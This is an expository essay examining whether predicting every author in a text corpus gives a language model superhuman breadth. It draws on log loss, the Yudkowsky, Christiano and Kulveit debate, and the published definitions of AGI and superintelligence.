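# Does predicting every author in a text corpus require superhuman breadth of expertise?

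## Text prediction and the many authors of a corpus

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, its corpus, by predicting what comes next at each point. The corpus has very many writers. Some were chemists, lawyers, poets or programmers, but much of the text comes from people with no special knowledge of their subject. Predicting all these writers well seems to require some of what each of them knew, and no single person knows all of that.

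Some writers argue that a good enough text predictor must be superhuman, because predicting every author takes expertise in every author's field and no human has expertise that broad. Others answer this breadth argument by saying that the predictor has many human-level skills but need not surpass human specialists at any of them. The disagreement depends partly on what "superhuman" means and partly on how text prediction works.

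### Tokens and log loss

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a list of 201,088 tokens and were trained on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge.

The training task is next-token prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token the author actually wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes each next token.

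Log loss measures how well the predictions did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The log loss is the average of the losses on all the tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token that had probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a token that had probability 1/50 has a loss of about 5.6 bits, so the log loss over the two is about 3.32 bits. Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, which here is 2 to the power 3.32, or about 10. This means that the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

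Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token's loss is also the smallest number of bits that will encode it for a reader who has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. The computer scientist Rafael Pass (2026) proved an exact version of this link in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. One can turn any next-token predictor into a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs, or the reverse, while changing the error by no more than 2. This matters for the breadth argument because any regularity in the corpus, whether in English spelling or organic chemistry, saves bits for a model that has learned it.

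### One predictor, many authors

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/1,000, the loss on that token is about 10 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that predicted only one kind of author would therefore do badly whenever another kind was writing.

Suppose the words "The charge was" occur many times in a corpus: 50% of the time in court reports, followed by "dismissed"; 30% in physics texts, followed by "negative"; and 20% in customers' messages about their bills, followed by "refunded". A model that treated every occurrence as a court report, giving 98% to "dismissed" and 1% to each of the other words, would have an average loss of 3.3 bits. A model that gave the three words 50%, 30% and 20% would have an average loss of 1.5 bits, the lowest any choice of probabilities can achieve.

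That holds in general. Let *p* be the true frequency of each continuation and *q* the model's probability for it. The average loss, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *q* over all continuations, has two parts. The first is the entropy of *p*, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows all the frequencies (1.5 bits in the example). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So the ideal predictor matches the mixture of everyone who wrote the text, with each author weighted by how often they would have produced the words so far.

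In a mixture, "dismissed" and "negative" each keep their own probability; the ideal predictor doesn't average them into something halfway between, which no author would write. The weights also shift with context. If the sentence before mentions an ion in a magnetic field, almost every text that begins this way comes from a physicist, so court reporters get almost no weight. After the opening of a weak school essay on acids, the best prediction includes the mistakes such essays tend to contain. A perfect predictor would thus reproduce expert chemistry in one place and bad chemistry in another, and correcting the bad chemistry would make its predictions less accurate.

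All of this describes the target of training, which real models only approximate. It also doesn't explain how a model that comes close works internally. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander also cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating the curve. The training task doesn't specify that method. "It only predicts the next token" therefore describes the task accurately, but people can infer little from it about which abilities the task produces.

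### Base models and post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may produce an answer, three more questions in the same style, or the wrong answer a careless writer would give, because the corpus contains examples of each.

Post-training is the training that developers apply after text prediction. They show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if most people would have got the problem wrong, so the target is no longer the mixture of authors. According to Raschka, prediction gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it.

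Every leading model of 2026 is post-trained. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the decisive early results came in mid-2023, when the company became confident that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for the log loss of its base models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes how little the figures differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The original breadth argument is about prediction alone, and a feat by a 2026 model is weak evidence about what prediction alone can do.

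### How the breadth idea arose

The question grew out of the hope that a machine that learns by imitating people might be no more capable than they are, so that people could continue to understand what it does and catch its errors. The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* says it is commonly believed that a model trained on human text can't be smarter than the smartest people who wrote it. Its author admits to having been confused about this for a long time.

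The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an influential early case against any such ceiling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Gwern tracks a model's loss during training, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the text sounds human for a few lines at a time but then contradicts itself, for example by describing a living character as dead. People achieve about 0.7 bits on the same task, and Gwern attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still lacks, such as common sense and an understanding of causality and other minds.

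The gains at this stage look tiny even when they depend on real understanding, which Gwern summarizes as "the last bits are deepest". He estimates that knowing Janelle is "she" and not "he" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the error. Specialist knowledge is needed even less often. Suppose one token in every 100,000 comes from a certain kind of chemical passage, and knowing the chemistry raises the probability of the right token from 1/50 to 1/2. That knowledge saves 4.6 bits on each of those tokens, but less than 0.0001 bits per token averaged over the corpus.

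Gwern acknowledged that he had long found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing, because a training method that works in principle might need more text than exists or far larger models than anyone could build. GPT-3 changed his mind. He compares the model to a single reader, though, asking what would follow if it predicted every string as well as "you" could, and a single reader is a poor judge of most specialist writing. The essay mentions breadth when it describes a model whose parts can do "anything from poetry to arithmetic", but Gwern does not develop this into a separate argument.

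In September 2022 another pseudonymous writer, janus, proposed that a base model is best understood as a simulator. A simulation of physics applies the same laws whatever objects it contains, and similarly one trained model can produce the text of a brilliant surgeon or a fool without being either. On this view, no single character's abilities limit the model, because it has to cover every character. Both sides of the later dispute can draw on this view, since it gives the model a range that no person has but also suggests that the model plays one character of human ability at a time.

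The breadth argument appears soon afterwards, in a comment on the forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* The post responds to a party guest's suggestion that language models could not surpass the people whose text they learn from. It argues that people are only part of what produces text. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then predicting those games well takes chess at Stockfish's level, even if a human typed in the moves. A commenter added the "trivial point" that human experts specialise, so a system that matches each expert in that expert's own field is far more capable than any particular human, even if it never combines one field with another.

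The argument in that comment doesn't depend on a chess engine or any superhuman feat. It also weakens the original hope in a way that the Stockfish example does not, because even if each of the model's skills is an ordinary human one, the person checking its work will usually have only a few of them.

By 2023, people answering the same question on forums were listing breadth of subject matter as a separate reason to expect superhuman ability, alongside speed, forecasting events, and reversing one-way calculations. One of them wrote that GPT-4 might already have broader knowledge than any human, "by some definition".

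*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, April 2023) is the best-known statement that predicting human text can take more than human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, asks whether predicting all the text on the internet requires only the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He answers that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, it has to work out what the experimenters learned only by running the experiment. Predicting which error a particular person will make also takes more than being equally prone to error. Yudkowsky even called the task harder than being a human, a comparison that drew objections.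 His main examples involve difficulties other than breadth, such as hashes (scrambled codes that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse) and events nobody foresaw, and the argument from breadth doesn't depend on them.

Yudkowsky and the others were writing about models that only predict. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question had become academic by 2024, since developers were by then adding synthetic data and several kinds of further training. It has since become less academic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released OpenAI's figures, argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. The predictors are also improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR,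 calculates from the same figures that log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, some seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports one researcher's concern that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. The figures are limited as evidence about breadth, because the test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase rather than the writing of chemists, lawyers and poets.

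## The breadth argument, premise by premise

The 2022 comment about specialists was a one-sentence version of the breadth argument, and a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave a slightly fuller one in 2023. The commenter argued that most people predict their own writing tolerably well and other people's badly, unless they are linguists, translators or very talented writers. But a GPT model learns to predict the styles of tens of thousands of notable writers and speakers, which the commenter called one "vector of superhumanness".

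Neither commenter listed the premises. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The corpus contains expert writing in every field and style.
2. Predicting an expert's text as well as possible takes that expert's knowledge.
3. Training scores one predictor on all of the text.
4. No human has all that knowledge.
5. So an ideal predictor has a range that no human has.
6. So it has superhuman cognition.

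Every step up to the claim about range concerns the ideal predictor, which has the lowest possible log loss. The last step adds the term "superhuman cognition", which appears in none of the premises.

### From expert writing to a range no human has

Experts write down only part of what they know. A surgeon's feel for tissue is an obvious example of what they leave out. *The Limit of Language Models*, an essay that builds on janus's idea of the simulator, concedes that most tacit knowledge has probably never been written down, and that some recorded knowledge is in a form models can't easily use. If "every field" covers everything experts can do, the first premise is false. But the argument only requires good writing in more fields than one person can master, and a few dozen would be enough.

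The essay defends the second premise by treating modelling as transitive. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model of the text is to that extent a model of dogs. This is convincing for facts that clearly affect word frequencies, but less so for skills, because writing fluently about chemistry may take much less than a chemist's ability.

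The third premise follows from log loss, which counts every token equally. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person setting a test would care only about the name of the country, but a model gets the same credit for predicting "rainy". People choose their tests from the small part of text that matters to them, and the model learns those subjects as a by-product of predicting everything. Ward A compares the model to a science fiction author who only wants to write better stories and ends up rivalling the top scientists in every field. Here Ward A assumes the second premise, though plenty of novelists write convincing scientists without being good at science.

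Almost everyone accepts that no human has all this knowledge. The claim about range then follows from a short proof. If we group the contexts in the corpus by subject, the total loss is the sum of *wᵢLᵢ* over all subjects, where *wᵢ* is the share of tokens in subject *i* and *Lᵢ* is the average loss on those tokens. A predictor with unlimited capacity can treat each context separately, so doing well in law never forces it to do worse in chemistry. Minimizing the total loss therefore requires minimizing every *Lᵢ*. If minimizing the loss in each subject requires the knowledge of that subject's experts, the ideal predictor has the knowledge of experts in every subject.

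This proof does not depend on the size of *wᵢ*. An ideal predictor has no avoidable loss on any subject, whether the subject supplies a tenth of the corpus or one token in a billion. But the size of the share matters a great deal for real models, because their capacity is limited.

### What the last step adds

To get from range to superhuman cognition, the argument needs a premise such as "anything that can use expert knowledge in more fields than any person can has superhuman cognition". The word "use" rules out encyclopedias, which also cover more fields than any person. The conclusion follows if we accept this premise. But if "superhuman" means beating the best chemist at chemistry, the argument fails, because the first five steps don't show that the predictor is better at chemistry than the chemists it predicts.

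The commenter titotal proposed a thought experiment in which an advanced GPT learns from every chess game humans have played, with all games played by computers removed. To predict Magnus Carlsen at the top of his game, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would be learning human chess, and titotal expects that Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often state the outcome before the events. If the winner is listed first in the training games, a user can start a new game with the statement that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play White at a superhuman level. titotal thinks that would still be pattern matching on human games. Either way, the superhuman play in Shlomi's reply comes from the order of the text, and adding other subjects to the corpus, such as law and poetry, wouldn't improve it.

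*The Limit of Language Models* argues for the conclusion differently. It treats all recorded human knowledge as a lower bound on what a predictor can learn in the limit, and expects powerful models to draw important new inferences that the record implies but nobody has yet put together. It concludes that text prediction "can scale to superintelligence". This connects breadth to abilities beyond any expert's, but it needs the further premise that drawing those inferences helps a model predict text that people did write. Nobody has written the inferences down, so training rewards a model for making them only where they help in this way. The essay also says that models may never reach the bound in practice, because of the limits of their data and design.

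Predicting a text is also different from writing one, and a model could be excellent at predicting a chemist's next word but still fail to write the chemist's paper. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* set out an argument for this by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. During training, a model predicts each word from the words the author actually wrote. When it writes a text itself, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. A model annotating a chess game might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, and then base its later moves on the missing queen. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, a text of 1,000 tokens has only about a 37% chance of containing no error, and halving the error rate only doubles the length the model can write with the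 same chance.

The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake, but others in the thread replied that models often correct their mistakes, especially when a user asks them to check their work. The problem also disappears for an ideal predictor, because its writing would have exactly the same statistics as the authors' writing. LeCun's argument is about how far the models people can train fall short of that ideal.

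### Is the task harder than being a human?

Yudkowsky's post contains the best-known attempt to close that gap. He called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of GPT models is "harder than being an actual human". One of his reasons is that an actress who can guess which mistakes you will make can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. Another is that a person may take an hour to write a rap battle, while the model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers. He concluded that, since the task is both different and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

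Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting the internet doesn't stop rewarding ability at the human level. But he rejected the comparison with being a human, because part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that task has no ceiling either. As an example, he cited a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which took a predictive model of an enormous number of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that, with no limit on performance, both tasks amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He thought the real differences lay in each system's data, architecture and resources. Alexander later drew the same parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, writing that a person predicts sense data at the level where an AI predicts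 tokens.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. A reply that continued Kulveit's objection called the comparison "a type error", because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies a level of performance. Predicting the signals of the retina well enough to live as a typical human is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but we learn little about any real system from that comparison. A more realistic level is predicting the internet as well as GPT-4 did, and then neither task is clearly harder. Humans can do the retinal task but can't predict the internet that well, while GPT-4 could do only the internet task. Failing at the other's task doesn't make either of them less intelligent overall, just as being able to store a random 50,000-digit number doesn't make a phone smarter than a person.

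Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins 33% of its games is no better than a random player. Christiano accepted that training towards perfect prediction could produce "wildly superhuman systems". But GPT-4 was nowhere near perfect, and he guessed that reaching its actual loss was much easier than doing the human task at a human level.

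This objection is weaker against the breadth argument than against Yudkowsky's sentence, because the breadth argument can be stated with a specific level of performance. For example, a model might have to predict chemists as well as a good chemist could, lawyers as well as a good lawyer could, and so on through fifty fields. No human meets that standard. A model could meet it and still be far from an ideal predictor, since it wouldn't need to factor large numbers or foresee the news.

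The commenter who complained of a type error granted this much. The commenter called GPT-4 clearly "width superhuman" because its task is roughly to model the written output of all humanity, which a single human mind is poorly suited to do. The comment compares it to Amazon's recommendation system, which beats any person at choosing products for a hundred million customers, though a person who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer. Similarly, the commenter thought humanity as a whole would do better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person and read everything that person wrote. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they come from a critic of the "harder than being a human" claim, who accepts that a 2023 model had superhuman range without taking this as a sign of greater intelligence in general.

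### What training rewards and what a model learns

Yudkowsky's defenders said that his sentence was only about the direction in which training pushes a model. One of them, replying to a critical review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that better predictions still lower the loss at a human level of ability, so training still favours improvement. Another pointed out that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. On this reading, the claim is correct. It refutes the idea that training on human-written text must limit a model to human ability, but it leaves open how much any particular model will improve.

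Kulveit illustrated the difference with the lottery. People have every incentive to predict the winning numbers, but that tells you almost nothing about what they can do. Someone else in the discussion objected that training is more than an incentive, because a model that predicts badly gets modified, whereas nobody performs brain surgery on a person after each wrong guess. A commenter on Kulveit's side replied that brains also change when their predictions fail. This commenter then offered readers $1 million to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and asked whether the very hard task and the large reward had made them any smarter. The objector said they hadn't, but joked about having predicted their own sensory input quite well while sitting in a quiet room for those five minutes. The joke has a point, since an easy stretch of input gives a predictor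 little to learn from, however hard the task is in the limit.

Whether training produces an ability depends a good deal on whether it rewards small improvements. It doesn't reward them for hashes. As one commenter explained, even a model that raised its chance of producing the right hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would do better in training by guessing each character at its ordinary frequency. Another commenter had seen GPT respond to a request to hash a word with a string that had the right length and the right characters but was otherwise nonsense. Training can reach much of expert knowledge by many small steps, each of which improves prediction. For example, learning one more chemical reaction immediately improves a few predictions, even for a model that knows little other chemistry.

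Some of those steps may be too small to affect a real model. A commenter who compared training to compression argued that each learned pattern has to be "worth its weight", and that the corpus contains many easier sequences to learn first. The rare chemical knowledge in the earlier example saved only about 0.00005 bits per token overall. A pattern in English that makes every tenth token 5% more probable than before saves 0.007 bits per token, about 150 times as much. A model with limited capacity should learn the English pattern first and the rarest specialities last. It could therefore sound like an expert long before it had the expert's knowledge.

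A weak predictor can lower its loss by learning style well before it learns facts. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* shows this with the output of a small model that can run on a laptop. Given a question about who was president in 1880, the model continued with invented facts in the vocabulary of a political history textbook. The article stresses that this model was a very weak predictor.

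The most thorough sceptic in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post saw no reason to think that existing architectures, at a realistic size and with the text available, would ever become near-perfect predictors. The sceptic added that apparent exponential growth usually turns out to be an S-shaped curve, so talk of perfect prediction is irrelevant to real systems. The reply distinguished between the abilities a model's weights could hold and those that training is likely to find. Progress in training had not flattened by late 2026, when Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's log loss on code was falling faster than before. But the sceptic is right that a theorem about the ideal predictor can't be used to determine where the curve will end.

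In the annual review on LessWrong, a forum where the post appeared, voters ranked it 36th among the posts of 2023. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that 6,264 posts were written that year and 662 were nominated. Reviewers disagreed about the post's reasoning. One, who expected language models to be a dead end, still thought that Yudkowsky had made a valid point with reasonable arguments. Another thought that he had reached a correct conclusion by an invalid step, and attributed the post's popularity to that conclusion and the author's fame.

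A third reviewer asked whether the post was a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The reviewer considered the bold claim, that GPT's task is harder than the task of being a human, false. More intelligent people do better at the human task too, so intelligence above the human level would still improve performance at it. The modest claim, that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task, is true. The reviewer also noted that if the aim was to show that GPTs think differently from people, whether their task is different matters much more than whether it is harder.

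Someone defending the breadth argument can make the same retreat, from the bold claim that a model has superhuman cognition to the modest claim that it covers more fields than any person. Evidence for the modest claim, such as a model's high marks in twenty subjects, doesn't by itself support the bold one.

### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. He then asked whether a model would do its most useful thinking first and use the result to predict a person's words, or whether the predicted words would themselves be the useful thinking, as when a model writes out the steps a person would take. The loss function alone can't settle that question.

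Christiano proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, and the copied steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason that they do when a person takes them. He thought that models' tacit knowledge about news stories, which people lack, helps with direct prediction, but that copying human steps seemed the most useful approach for most economically relevant work. A near-perfect predictor would have almost no use for the copied steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built one, so whether copying human reasoning helps the models that matter remains an empirical question.

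If a model that covers many fields works mostly by copying, it responds to a chemistry problem with the steps a chemist would write down, and to a contract with what a lawyer would write. It has a range that no human has, but its skill in each field is roughly that of the people it learned from. A chemist could follow its chemistry but not its work on contracts.

Now suppose that, to predict chemists, the model has worked out a way of representing molecules that no chemist uses. Its range is the same as before, but chemists' methods no longer limit its ability in chemistry, and a chemist might not understand how it reaches its answers. Only this second model provides much support for the claim of superhuman cognition beyond its range.

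Breadth gives some reason to expect a little thinking that the model found for itself rather than copied from people. A large model is trained on more news stories than any person has read, and patterns that show up only across millions of stories can't be copied from any one journalist's reasoning. These patterns may be shallow, such as how stories of a certain type tend to end, so they don't show that the model understands events better than journalists do. The commenter who called GPT-4 "width superhuman" expected a mixture of clever algorithms that the model found for itself because they help with prediction and others that it took from human text.

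### Where the disagreement remains

The corpus covers far more fields than one person can master, and training scores a single model on all of them. Kulveit, Christiano and Yudkowsky could all accept these points. They could also accept that an ideal predictor would have an inhuman range if predicting experts' words requires the experts' knowledge. That premise is still in dispute, and it matters even more for trained models, which can lower their loss by learning how experts sound.

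The other open premise, left unstated in the last step, is that a wide enough range of human-level skills amounts to superhuman cognition. People may disagree about this even if they agree on every fact about what a model can do. There is also a factual question about how much of the ideal predictor's range trained models acquire, especially in subjects that make up a tiny part of the corpus.

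## What "superhuman" can mean: one person, the best specialist, or a team

People who call a text predictor superhuman may mean any of three very different achievements: beating any one person, beating the best specialist in some field, or beating a whole team.

### Three standards

Under the single-person standard, a model is superhuman if it covers more fields at expert level, or scores higher on average across fields, than any one person. Under the best-specialist standard, it has to do the work of at least one field better than the best human in that field. Under the team standard, it has to beat a group of specialists who can confer and have ample time.

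Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a poet each score 90 out of 100 in their own field and 20 in the other two, while a model scores 80 in all three. The specialists can also work as a team, giving each question to the member who knows its field.

| | Chemistry | Law | Poetry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43 |
| Poet | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43 |
| Model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
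| Team | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The model easily passes the single-person standard, with an average almost twice that of any individual. It fails the best-specialist standard because in each field someone scores 10 points higher. It also scores below the team, which averages 90 without any member having to learn anything new.

A model that beat such a team would pass all three standards. In each field, the team is at least as good as its best member, so a model with a higher average than the team must beat the best member in at least one field and have a higher average than any individual. But a model can pass either of the other two standards without passing any other. Stockfish passes only the specialist standard, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. The model in the table passes only the one-person standard, because it covers many fields but isn't the best at any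 of them.

The average becomes a very weak test when there are many fields. With fifty fields, a specialist who scores 90 in one and 20 in the rest averages 21.4. A model that scored 25 in everything would have a higher average than every such specialist, despite being far below a specialist's level in every field. This matters for claims of transcendence, which means that a model's average score exceeds that of every individual whose data it learned from. Counting the fields in which a model is an expert avoids the problem, but the count depends on the score required to be an expert. If that score is 75, the model in the table is an expert in three fields and each person in one, but if it is 85, the model isn't an expert in any field.

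### How published definitions treat range

The best-known scheme for grading AI systems, "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), measures depth and range separately. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Position*. It grades generality as narrow or general, and performance on five levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Above the lowest level, the comparison is with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's performance in chemistry is compared with that of chemists.

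"Levels of AGI" calls AlphaFold superhuman but narrow because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists can. This applies the best-specialist standard to a single task. A system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence, which can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

A system with range but without that depth ranks much lower. A "Competent AGI", the second of the five levels, has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. If those tasks include the work of chemists, lawyers, translators and engineers, no person has ever done this. A system could therefore pass the single-person standard and still be three levels below "Superhuman".

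*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. On their scale, a model that learned a new field as well as it knew its existing ones would become more general without getting better at anything it could already do.

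Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of one well-educated adult. They explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do. So they would call the range of expertise in the breadth argument superhuman, but they don't require it for AGI.

Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, vision, hearing and several kinds of memory. One of the ten, general knowledge, covers only what most educated people know or have at least come across, so a model earns no extra points in that category for knowing pharmacology or maritime law. GPT-5, released in 2025, earned 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none of the 10 for storing new long-term memories. It scored 57% overall, compared with 27% for GPT-4.

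A predictor of many authors knows many subjects, but these scores measure a range of abilities. A person who knows one profession can also find the way home, recognise a tune and remember yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower overall than well-educated people, although far smarter at some tasks. The breadth argument is consistent with that conclusion because it is only about subjects.

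Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that superhuman intelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it isn't better or faster at the tasks humans can do.

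The ideal predictor in the breadth argument doesn't fit neatly into the categories of speed, collective or quality superintelligence. It has the knowledge of a collective but no members. It may be fast, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It could do a job that needs fifty kinds of expertise, which no individual can do in practice but fifty people could do together. Whether this makes it a quality superintelligence depends on whether "humans" in the definition means individuals or humanity as a whole.

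Other researchers reserve the word for depth. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, suggest that superintelligence means outperforming the best human experts in specialised domains, for example by proving an unsolved conjecture in number theory. This is close to the best-specialist standard, and showing that a model meets it requires comparing the model with those experts. They trained a medical model on 24,000 reasoning tasks that they generated from a database of medical facts. It outperformed other reasoning models in all 15 categories of their test, but the test did not compare it with leading doctors. They describe the model as a step towards medical superintelligence.

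Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, and that we overlook how bad we are at other things. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but they conclude that he is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. If they are right, a model may pass the best-specialist standard in a field where people happen to be weak, and we can't infer much from that about its abilities elsewhere.

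### Why human experts are narrow

The breadth argument assumes that no human has expert knowledge of every field. The economist Benjamin Jones offers an explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). He observes that knowledge can't be transferred like property. Everyone is born with very little of it and learns at a limited rate. As a field accumulates discoveries, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for their own work, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

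Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. The average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. The evidence on age is weaker than the rest because Jones had to find birth dates through a public website, which gave him a non-random sample of about 56,000 inventors.

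In fields where inventions build on more earlier work, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but, unexpectedly, people weren't noticeably older when they first invented something. Jones's explanation is that people choose their careers, and few would spend an extra ten years studying for one field if they could earn the same in another without doing so. Instead, people in the field with more to learn each learn a smaller part of it.

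The invention of the microprocessor is an example of this. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip design. According to the history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk that the human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. If so, someone who lived for a thousand years and forgot nothing could master chemistry, law and poetry by ordinary study, and a text predictor with the same range would not exceed what a human mind can do in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both points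 can be right, since a lifetime is too short to acquire that range even if no single field is too difficult to learn.

### Is range a power or a quantity?

Some people regard breadth of expertise as a cognitive ability in itself, because a single mind with many skills doesn't need to hold meetings, translate between specialities or search for the right colleague. Hoff and Mazor needed Faggin to turn their idea into a chip, but a mind with the knowledge of all three could have done it alone.

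Grace's guide partly supports this view. A group can work only on tasks that it can split into parts, and it spends more effort on communication than one fast mind does. Ten people looking for the same fact on the internet will find it only a bit sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. Grace considers diversity a possible exception, since the members of a group often know different things and think in different ways. But she points out that a single fast system could also take varied approaches at different times. A predictor of many authors might be such a system.

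We can estimate how much this matters by treating the scores in the table as percentage chances of getting a step right. Take a job with one step in each of the three fields. A specialist working alone completes it correctly 3.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the model does so 51% of the time. The team succeeds 73% of the time if both handovers between members go well. If each handover has less than about an 84% chance of going well, the model beats the team, even though it is worse than the responsible specialist at every step.

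The team standard removes most of this advantage, because specialists with ample time can question each other until they clear up their misunderstandings. But they still have to know whom to ask. A chemist who doesn't realise that a problem has a legal side won't call a lawyer, however much time there is.

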